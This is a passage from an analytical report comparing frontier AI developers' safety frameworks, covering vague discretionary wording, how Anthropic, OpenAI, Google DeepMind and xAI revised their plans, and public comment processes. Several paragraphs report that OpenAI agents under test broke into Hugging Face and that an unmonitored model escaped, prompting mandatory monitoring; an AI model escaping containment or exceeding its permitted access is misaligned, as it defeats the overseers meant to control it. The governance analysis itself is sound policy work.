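This is useful evidence against a company's claim that a particular commitment is impossible or premature, because at least one competitor has already put something similar in writing. It is much weaker evidence that a single company could carry out all the commitments together. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less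 pressure to act on them.

The 54% figure is probably also a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick out scores that the graders set too generously. It doesn't measure safety, since it could rise if companies copied one another's wording and changed nothing else.

Even the hypothetical company would miss almost half of the benchmark. It would score lowest on risk analysis, at 39%, because for many of those criteria none of the twelve had published a strong provision to copy.

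### Promises that nobody can break

Some provisions score badly because the company keeps the right to decide later. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important actions, including pausing development. They argue that such discretionary language leaves outsiders little to check.

Under Google DeepMind's third framework, for example, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Post-market monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release. The company complies with this provision whether or not it ever updates a safety case. An outsider who sees no update cannot tell whether the company found nothing, dismissed what it found, or did no monitoring.

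A testable version would replace each vague phrase with something observable:

| Current wording | Problem for an outsider | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| "may be updated" | Acting and not acting both comply. | The company will review the safety case and re-test the safeguards at least every six months. |
| "if deemed necessary" | Nobody outside knows who decides, or on what grounds. | A named officer will also order a review within 30 days of any confirmed case in which users defeat the safeguards. |
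| "by post-market monitoring" | The monitoring might be thorough or almost non-existent. | The company will publish the date of each review, what it monitored, and whether it changed anything. |

The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and any stated limit would make the promise easier to check. Microsoft already commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, so that interval has a precedent. With the new wording, an outsider could tell whether a review took place on time, but would still need an auditor to find out whether the company had hidden an incident or done the review badly.

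Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion can be sensible when nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. A company can keep some discretion and still let the public see when it uses it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, but promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to act. Critics of this exception would therefore have a good chance of finding out when Anthropic had used it.

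The study's method calls for lower scores for vague wording, but the study does not seem to apply this rule consistently. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". This scored 50% on the criterion for halting work, as did OpenAI's firmer promise to halt development. Google DeepMind's clause on updating safety cases contributed to another score of 50%, the joint highest on that criterion. The overall scores may therefore understate how much the companies have left to their own discretion.

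### Is the field just too young?

Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may partly reflect how new the field is, and that the industries they used as a model had decades to develop their methods. This fits Karnofsky's argument that companies need practice before they can write rigorous plans.

A longer plan also isn't necessarily a safer one. Amazon received the highest score for security measures, 74%, partly because its plan gave nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. That detail makes the plan easier to assess, but a company with equally good security and a shorter description would have scored lower. A brief plan may also be reasonable for a company whose models are less capable. Cohere, which came last, explained that it left out some risks, such as AI systems that copy themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Readers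 may think this is a mistake, but they can at least examine the reason.

MIRI's critics answer that newness may explain why a plan is weak, but it doesn't make the plan safe to rely on. Collman and colleagues point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was invented. Society could survive that delay because even a terrible crash kills a limited number of people. They do not think anyone can assume that deaths from advanced AI would be similarly limited.

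The scores suggest a more practical answer, which does not depend on how likely extinction is. The gap between the median and the best available provisions is 55 percentage points in governance, but only 22 in risk analysis, where companies may need methods that nobody has invented. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors, so an AI company can adopt these without waiting for new science. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks had no executive risk officer, and seven had no role for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance may be less a lack of known methods than companies' failure to adopt them.

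Some of these companies may have the arrangements without describing them in their frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, are large firms with established corporate governance, but they scored only 25% and 21%. This would not explain missing promises to outsiders, which are of little use unless the outsiders know about them. None of the twelve companies committed to letting external evaluators report independently and without suppression, and all scored zero on that criterion. They could make this promise without any advance in the science of AI risk, though they would have to accept that some reports might be embarrassing.

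## What became of plans first published as drafts?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their first safety frameworks were provisional, and all four have since replaced them, as promised. It is less clear whether the plans improved, because most of the later versions are stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Company | First label | Promised next step | What followed | Stronger | Weaker or still open |
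|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Early iteration", September 2023 | Write the safeguards for its fourth safety level before any model reached the third | Major rewrites in October 2024 and February 2026, and six smaller revisions up to July 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do; no fixed safety levels for future models |
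| OpenAI | "Beta", December 2023 | A revised version during 2025 | Version 2 in April 2025; another rewrite announced in August 2026 | Public reports on safeguards | Persuasion no longer tracked; looser conditions for release |
| Google DeepMind | "Exploratory", May 2024 | Full implementation by early 2025 | New versions in February and September 2025, and an update in April 2026 | More kinds of risk covered | In the September 2025 version, misalignment thresholds still illustrative and no stated limit on acceptable risk |
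| xAI | "Draft", February 2025 | An update within three months | New versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 | Current models covered; wider risk assessment | Numerical limits added, then removed; softer promises about emergencies |

The other eight companies have less of a record, since none has revised its framework more than once.

### xAI's draft and its successors

xAI printed "Draft" on every page of its first framework. The company expected the framework to apply only to future models "not currently in development", and planned to release an update within three months. Some press reports place the draft at the Seoul summit. That summit took place in May 2024, and xAI's draft quotes model scores from January 2025. The draft came out at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline that xAI and the other signatories had accepted in Seoul.

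The draft's restriction to future models left out the systems that xAI was about to release. It did not cover Grok 4 because xAI had begun training that model around September 2024, according to a data disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025). xAI then missed its deadline of 10 May 2025 and released Grok 4 in July, before it had a framework that covered the model.

The draft also set no actual limits. For each of eleven measures of dangerous knowledge or behaviour, xAI put a letter such as X where the limit should go, with a suggested figure beside it. For example, the suggested limit on a test of practical virology skills was a score of 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and the best language models already scored 35.4%. Since xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if scores stayed within the limits, adopting this figure would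 have forced it to reduce what its models could do for users. The suggested limit was also lower than an existing model's score on three more of the six weapons-related tests.

The next version appeared on 20 August 2025, 102 days after the deadline. The table compares it with the draft and the two later frameworks.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
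| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | Current and future models | Current and future models | Frontier models, from training until after release |
| Limit for biology and chemistry | Blanks with suggested figures | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Same | No figure |
| Limit for dishonesty | Blank, with under 50% suggested | Under 50% on one test | Same | No figure |
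| Scale of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Condition for release | Scores within the limits, with room for exceptions | The two limits above, weighed with other factors | Same, plus a review before release | xAI finds the risks acceptable |
| Response to an imminent threat | xAI "would" alert the authorities and shut the system down | xAI "may" do so | xAI "may" do so | xAI "may" shut the system down, and will report to the authorities where the law requires it |

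Zhu counted five public versions of xAI's framework, so there is at least one more text than these four.

In August, xAI (2025) turned only one of the draft's eleven suggested figures into a real limit. That limit was for MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. xAI also added a new limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. It wrote that it planned to add more thresholds and repeated the sentence in December, but had added none by June.

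The safeguards against biological and chemical weapons did become more definite in August. In the draft, xAI had named filters as one measure it might use. In the August version, it described filters that check conversations for help with five steps towards such a weapon, including getting round controls on laboratory supplies. Outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, helped identify the steps.

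In August, xAI weakened its promises about emergencies. The draft had called them potential steps but described what the company "would" do, and the August version changed every "would" to "may". The company also widened an exemption that lets trusted users ask restricted questions, naming large business customers as well as safety auditors. xAI had made the firmer promises about models that did not yet exist, and it loosened them in the version that applied to models people were using. The draft therefore gave readers a misleading idea of what xAI would later promise, though a lawyer might consider the changes ordinary caution.

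xAI rewrote little for the December version, which it produced to comply with California's law. The description of one laboratory test even has a footnote and a page number from the August document stuck in the middle of a sentence. The more important additions were a lower threshold for severe harm, taken from the law, and a review of internal use before a wide rollout. xAI also introduced periodic audits of whether it follows the framework, but gave the job to its "risk owners", the employees responsible for the risks in question.

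The June 2026 framework is much more of a rewrite. xAI (2026) now assesses four kinds of risk taken from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It promises a full assessment at least once a year, with estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is. It also promises to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for safety. As written, this rule is firmer than the draft's, which let xAI exceed a limit if it thought the benefits outweighed the risk.

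In the June version, xAI does not state what it considers acceptable. It mentions risk tiers without setting them out and no longer names the tests it uses. Readers of the December version could ask xAI what share of restricted questions its latest model answered, but the June version gives no such figure to ask about. xAI also removed the section on what results it might publish.

xAI's treatment of cyberattacks looks more like learning. In August and December 2025, it relied on training its models to refuse criminal requests, because outside testers had found the models weaker than a human professional at hacking. By June 2026, it accepted that frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring.

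### OpenAI and Google DeepMind drop their labels

OpenAI labelled its framework "Beta" for sixteen months. In a progress note for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) promised a revised version later that year, and it published version 2 about ten weeks afterwards.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI also began publishing Safeguards Reports. According to The Decoder, these describe a new model's protections and assess how well they work, and they accompany existing reports on what the model can do.

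OpenAI's beta allowed the release of models with at most "medium" risk, but the new version loosened this rule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said the change must not raise the overall level of risk. Experts disagreed about the new version, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an update that no law required.

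OpenAI also reduced its tracked categories from four to three by dropping persuasion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company should track a danger long before it becomes a problem, because waiting may leave too little time to deal with it. The only explanation he found in the rules was that they covered harms that are instantaneous or impossible to remedy. He saw some sense in that distinction but did not think it excused the omission. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, includes tiers for a related risk, harmful manipulation.

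OpenAI announced the next rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026, after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, it cited the breach and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It had since made close monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power.

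OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, three months after the announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, and linked to the April 2025 framework. That older framework still had some effect, because the designation required stronger safeguards for Astra.

OpenAI's practices have changed faster than its framework. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses teams of its strongest models to attack the systems that contain them, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. These measures respond directly to the breach and suggest that OpenAI learned from it. For now, though, outsiders have to piece together the company's current rules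 from an old framework and a series of posts.

Google DeepMind's framework has a less eventful history, and there is less evidence about it. The company published an exploratory framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025, about when it had hoped to finish implementing the first. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version in September 2025, which added new areas of risk and which they called the company's most comprehensive approach yet. Their announcement includes an update dated 17 April 2026. Publishing a new version does not prove that a company has put the old one into practice. The third version, published sixteen months after the first, still used the word "exploratory" for its treatment of misalignment.

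### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic keeps a dated public record of its revisions. It links to a redline, a copy that marks each change from the previous version, for four of the first eight versions. It lists none for version 3.0, which replaced so much of the text that a redline might not have helped.

Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, along with an account of where it had failed to follow the policy in the first year. It had completed one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed the tests to establish a safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in each case.

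Anthropic found these problems by trying to follow a rough plan, which is the process Karnofsky had in mind when he argued for early publication. The remedies mostly made the plan easier to follow. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also doubled the time in which a model could gain a dangerous ability before anyone tested for it.

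Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, version 2.1 added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into a lower one for fully automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress.

In May, with version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded sophisticated insiders in general, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The old standard may have been unrealistic, since defending against one's own skilled employees is very difficult, but Anthropic relaxed it in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 protections and had to comply.

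The threshold for AI research changed in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, two weeks after noting that it had become hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer includes the threshold for entry-level work. Under this version, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

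Anthropic set a much higher threshold for automated research but partly kept the written argument about misalignment that the lower threshold required. The company now makes this argument in its risk reports, under a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly commit serious sabotage.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise that the company would not train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the change meant that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as capable.

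Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint achieves little unless others do the same. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

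A narrow version of the pause remains. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it decides for itself whether the condition applies. In version 3.1, it added a reminder that it may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it was already free to do.

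Karnofsky, who pushed for the rewrite from inside the company, defended it mainly by arguing that the old security standard could not be met. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold discouraged it from admitting that a model had done so.

These problems are serious, but they have different remedies. Competition could justify an exception for cases in which a rival had released an equally dangerous model, and Version 2.2 already included one. If the security standard was unachievable, Anthropic could have rewritten it. If the company had an incentive to misjudge its own models, it could have let outsiders judge them. None of these arguments alone shows that the company had to give up the general promise, but they are stronger together because a company facing all three problems might have ended up with so many exceptions that the promise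 meant little.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word. He also accepts that the earlier versions modestly strengthened Anthropic's safeguards, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and helped put the idea into American state law. Still, he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another, even if a good reason for breaking a promise lessens the harm.

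In a second post, Mowshowitz treated version 3.0 as a new document and called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents at any time, and he found little that would bind the company. He thought the parts most likely to matter were the regular risk reports, the roadmap of safety goals, and the requirement that senior leaders and the board approve large advances. He also cited Peter Wildeford's test, which is that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has largely failed if the company does not follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it leads.

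Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree more about the purpose of a published policy than about the text of this one. Karnofsky wants a policy to push a company towards ambitious but achievable work, while Mowshowitz wants it to let outsiders predict what the company will do when safety requires large sacrifices. The new policy is better suited to Karnofsky's purpose, and the roadmap provides some early evidence on whether it achieves it.

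In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals. One, launching a set of ambitious security research projects, was easy to meet, and the company replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. A harder goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The company had only moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished the work on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it has kept the original wording and target date online, so readers can check that it did not lower the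 goal before declaring success.

The policy has continued to change. In version 3.2, released in April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, a say in outside reviews. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July and appears to have still been the latest version in mid-November. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. These changes concern two thresholds, the dates that reports must cover, and the rules on redaction and review.

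Anthropic may also have begun using the new policy. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing. This is weak, second-hand evidence, and it does not show whether the policy changed what the company did.

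### Telling learning from retreat

Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, so it seems unlikely that revision usually leads to firmer plans. Not every weaker commitment was necessarily a retreat, because a company may discover that a rule was useless or impossible to follow. To judge whether a change was a retreat, an outsider has to look at how and when the company made it.

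The timing of Anthropic's revisions is somewhat suspicious. Anthropic relaxed its security standard in the month it had to meet it, and removed a research threshold soon after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. A company has most to gain from loosening a rule just before compliance becomes difficult, but that is also when it learns most about whether the rule works. The timing alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic was avoiding its rules or correcting them.

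A change is easier to judge when the company gives evidence for it. Anthropic's account of its first year lists the tests it completed late or did badly, so readers can judge whether a longer testing interval was a sensible response. xAI gave no reason for dropping its limit on restricted questions. It may have found a better measure, its newer models may have failed the old one, or it may have adopted the format of the European code. Each explanation would call for a different reaction, but the public can't tell from what xAI has disclosed which is correct.

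A company can also make up for dropping a promise if outsiders can check its replacement equally well. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with reports that tell outsiders more about the risks, but outsiders lost a clear point at which they could demand a pause or accuse the company of breaking its word. xAI replaced two numerical limits with its own judgement of what is acceptable, which leaves outsiders with less information and weaker grounds for such an accusation, even if its internal assessments have improved.

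A company may become more careful even as it weakens its written plan. OpenAI loosened its written conditions for release in 2025, yet in 2026 it paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions followed a serious breach, so the written plan was only part of the reason for them. Still, outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to precautions it has never promised to keep.

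OpenAI's promised rewrite will help outsiders see which of these precautions last. If the new framework commits the company to training without live internet access and to a safety review at each stage, readers can check later versions against it. If those measures appear only in blog posts, OpenAI could drop them without revising its framework.

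## Does public feedback change these plans?

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, it wrote that it intended "to involve external organizations" as its approach developed, but it did not announce a public comment period. A developer can get outside advice by consulting experts it chooses, by holding a comment period in which anyone can respond before it adopts the text, or by publishing the finished plan and hearing criticism afterwards.

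Comments have helped change public documents, most clearly the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There is less evidence that public criticism changes companies' own frameworks. The traceable outside influences on those frameworks are mostly advisers, rival companies and accidents.

### How companies take advice

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to comment before it does.

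Outside experts have a clearer role in Anthropic's risk reports. The company says it will usually seek feedback from "trusted external parties" on a draft report, and any feedback goes to the two executives who approve the final version. These experts can influence how Anthropic judges its models, but the policy gives them no similar role in setting its requirements.

OpenAI's process is also internal. Under its April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. To choose which dangers to cover, the company draws on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". The legal framework it published in May 2026 adds the European Commission to that list.

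Neither company's procedure for changing its main framework includes a public comment period. xAI consulted selected specialists on its weapons filters. Google DeepMind received detailed criticism on a public forum after it published its first framework.

Consulting experts lets a company share confidential material and ask about details that few members of the public would understand. But the company chooses the experts, and if it doesn't publish their advice, outsiders can't tell whether the company followed it.

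### What became of the criticism

OpenAI's beta framework is a useful test because critics made specific requests and the company later published a full revision. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, reviewed the first OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks in *Scaling AI Safely*. It thought both did more good than harm, but found them underspecified and not cautious enough. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the framework and recommended changes. The table compares five of these critics' requests with what OpenAI did in version 2.

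| Request | Who made it | OpenAI's version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer requirements for safeguards | Forum post | Guidelines for each capability threshold, and reports on how well the safeguards work |
| More detailed testing procedures | Federation | More detail on how to draw out a model's full ability |
| Power for safety staff to veto decisions | Forum post | No veto; OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group |
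| A stated limit on acceptable risk, giving both likelihood and severity | Federation | A definition of severe harm, but no acceptable probability |
| Coverage of persuasion | Federation | Persuasion dropped from the framework |

OpenAI added detail where critics had asked for it, but it did not accept the two requests that would have limited its freedom to decide. It also gave less priority to safety drills, although the forum post had praised its emergency planning. Five requests are too few to estimate a success rate, and OpenAI may have made the improvements for its own reasons.

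In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanks external researchers and industry peers for their contributions to version 2, without linking them to particular changes. In the framework's footnotes, OpenAI writes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

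These footnotes are better evidence of influence than the general thanks. They also support part of Karnofsky's case for early publication, because a competitor borrowed from the imperfect plans that Anthropic and Meta published. But a company may find it easier to copy a competitor's method than to accept limits that critics propose on its decisions.

Criticism of version 2 had a less direct effect. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It described the attention to misaligned models used inside the company as welcome, but the proposed safeguards against them as worrying.

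More than a year later, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security. If the monitoring now detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The blog post had not predicted that breach, but it had identified the general weakness. OpenAI made large changes within weeks of the accident, so they were evidently possible. An earlier comment period might not have persuaded the company to make them, but it could have required OpenAI to explain publicly why it thought its existing safeguards were enough.

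### Public documents opened for comment

Several public bodies and non-profits have asked for comments on drafts of their AI guidance. These documents differ from a company's framework because no single developer controls the text, but they are the best available evidence of what a comment period can achieve.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, published its guidance on deploying AI models safely in autumn 2023. It gave the public more than ten weeks to comment, until 15 January 2024, and expected to publish an update that spring. Before publishing the guidance, it had spent months consulting experts, including people affiliated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These experts helped decide the structure of the guidance, which was already in place when the public could comment.

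The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice at an earlier stage. The Federation of American Scientists wrote its review of the company frameworks in reply to a NIST request for information about managing AI risks. NIST published its draft guidance on the misuse of AI models in July 2024 and took comments for about six weeks. It issued a second draft for comment in January 2025, which let people see how NIST had responded and object again.

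California's expert group on frontier AI published a draft report in March 2025 and asked for feedback. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-rights organisation, supported the draft's emphasis on transparency and suggested several additions:

- Companies should disclose how they decide that a risk is low enough to release a model, as well as their technical safeguards.
- They should describe their tests in enough detail for independent experts to repeat them.
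- The group should consider how to encourage companies to let qualified outsiders assess models before release.
- It should also consider regular reports, because many small updates can add up to a large change in a model without any one of them prompting a new system card.

These suggestions are specific enough that a reader could check the final report for them, but finding one there would not prove that the Center's comment caused the change. Others may have suggested the same thing, or the group may already have planned it. For example, Anthropic later committed to publishing regular risk reports, but nothing in its policy links that decision to the Center's proposal.

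### The drafting of the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a fuller drafting history. Independent chairs led the drafting and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had two weeks to send written comments on the first draft. The final text appeared in July 2025.

AI developers responded jointly to the second draft in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They thanked the chairs for considering their earlier concerns and welcomed changes to the list of risks that companies would have to assess. The chairs had narrowed "Persuasion and Manipulation" to "Large-scale, harmful manipulation" and removed both misinformation and the "homogenization of knowledge", the worry that AI might make people's knowledge more uniform.

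The developers then asked the chairs to remove large-scale discrimination from the list. They argued that it depends mostly on how people use a model, so a developer can't easily measure it in the model itself. The request appears to have succeeded, because the frameworks xAI and OpenAI later wrote to comply with the Code do not list discrimination among the risks they cover.

This is fairly good evidence that comments mattered, though it does not show that the companies alone caused the change. The chairs had already asked on their feedback form whether discrimination belonged on the list, so they may have had doubts before the companies wrote. Other participants may also have raised the same point. People who wanted to keep discrimination on the list would need to see the chairs' reasons to understand the decision.

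The companies did not get everything they wanted from the first round. The second draft still required them to give outside evaluators partial or full access to a model's inner workings. The companies called this a "red line" because it might expose their intellectual property and weaken their security. They wanted to limit evaluators to the kind of interface that customers' software uses and give them no right to publish their results.

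The companies also suggested letting a provider give a general statement about its testing instead of describing every test and result. They opposed repeating evaluations every six months and preferred to repeat them after an important change to the model. These proposals could have saved work and protected secrets, but they would have left outsiders with less information to check how well a company had assessed its models.

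### What makes a comment period more than a formality

A comment period needs a deadline, and the developer should not adopt the plan before it passes. Without a deadline, critics don't know how long their advice can still be useful, and the company can finish the text whenever it likes. Partnership on AI gave a closing date for comments and a season for the update.

The developer should also publish the responses, with any confidential details removed. The companies marked every page of their joint paper on the EU Code "Confidential", but it is now public in the German parliament's lobby register, so readers can compare the companies' requests with later versions of the Code. Without such records, people who see only the drafts can't tell who asked for a change.

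Commenters also need to know why the developer rejected their proposals. In its change log, Anthropic explains many of its changes but doesn't list the suggestions it turned down. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research because of issues that had "come up in discussion". One question was whether a model would cross the threshold if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed it down enough that overall progress stayed steady. Anthropic decided it would not. It doesn't say in the log who raised the question or whether anyone argued for the opposite answer.

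A company that receives thousands of comments could group similar proposals and give a reason for accepting or rejecting each group, since it could not reasonably answer every comment. It could separately explain any decision to reject advice from several independent experts.

Finally, people need to know which rules apply while the company considers their comments. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the "critical" level. The framework also required the company to halt further development of a model with critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The update was still unfinished when OpenAI declared Astra critical, so the framework gave readers no standard for judging the new security measures.

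A simple solution would let a developer strengthen its safeguards immediately but make it wait for comments before weakening them. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard covers shows how this might work. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely than a stolen model to give a dangerous number of people unguarded access. It also argued that the few employees who could steal a model did not greatly affect the risk.

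Security experts could have tested both arguments during a short comment period. The old standard would have stayed in force meanwhile, so Anthropic might have had to delay a release or admit it was not complying. A comment period could be worth that disruption when the proposed change removes a protection, but it would be hard to justify for a correction to a definition. A developer could publish minor corrections at once and let outsiders ask for a review if they thought a correction had changed the substance.

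### Is there enough time?

The most obvious objection is that AI may advance too quickly for a slow consultation. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

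The table shows how much task length would grow during several review periods if either trend continued.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 89 days | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the first draft of the EU Code | 14 days | 12% | 8% |
| Anthropic's requested time for an external review of a risk report | 30 days | 26% | 19% |
| Comments on NIST's first draft on misuse | About 45 days | 42% | 29% |
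| Partnership on AI's comment period | At least 76 days | 81% | 54% |
| OpenAI's longest planned interval between framework reviews | One year | About 17 times as long | About 8 times as long |

These figures are only a rough guide. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows exactly how fast the best models are improving. A model that can do tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, a company that waits more than ten weeks for comments could end up with a framework written for noticeably weaker models.

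A month-long comment period is much less of a problem, especially since companies often take far longer than that to write their plans. Anthropic spent a year rewriting its plan, and OpenAI hasn't finished rewriting its own. Either company could have taken comments on an early version while its staff worked on the rest.

OpenAI could take this approach with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which gives initial guidelines for the safety cases that the company thinks developers should write before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company is still working on a framework to formalize these practices. It could set a deadline for comments on the guidelines and publish its responses with the framework.

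OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that government policy should "develop openly and repeatedly" because AI is changing so fast. It wants governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. The same reasoning would support regular comment periods on OpenAI's own framework, with urgent protections taking effect before the comments arrive.

A second objection is that consultation favours organised industry. The EU Code offers some support for this. The developers' joint paper proposed seven pages of detailed changes to individual measures, and writing such a response takes lawyers, technical staff and time. A very short comment period increases the advantage, because smaller groups may not finish reading the draft before it closes. Non-profits can write detailed responses too, as the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for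 Democracy & Technology did, but both are established organisations with professional staff.

The concern is weaker for a company's own framework, because the company already controls the text and a comment period would mainly give other people a chance to influence it. Rival developers might ask for looser rules, but publishing the responses would expose those requests. The company could also pay a few independent experts to respond, as long as it did not choose only friendly ones.

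A company might also use consultation to delay commitments. It could keep a plan open for comment indefinitely and answer every complaint by saying the text was only a draft. xAI's late update to its first draft shows the risk is real. A closing date would help only if the company also promised to keep its existing protections until it adopted the new plan. If it had no earlier framework, it could treat the draft's safeguards as binding from publication and use the comments to decide whether to change them.

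## What is kept from the public, and who sees it instead?

People can comment only on what a company lets them read. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold sensitive details from the public and share them with "trusted actors" instead, but do not specify how to do this. Most of the evidence on how such arrangements work comes from Anthropic. It has published rules for withholding parts of its risk reports, and outsiders have reviewed several of those reports.

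### Four reasons for withholding information

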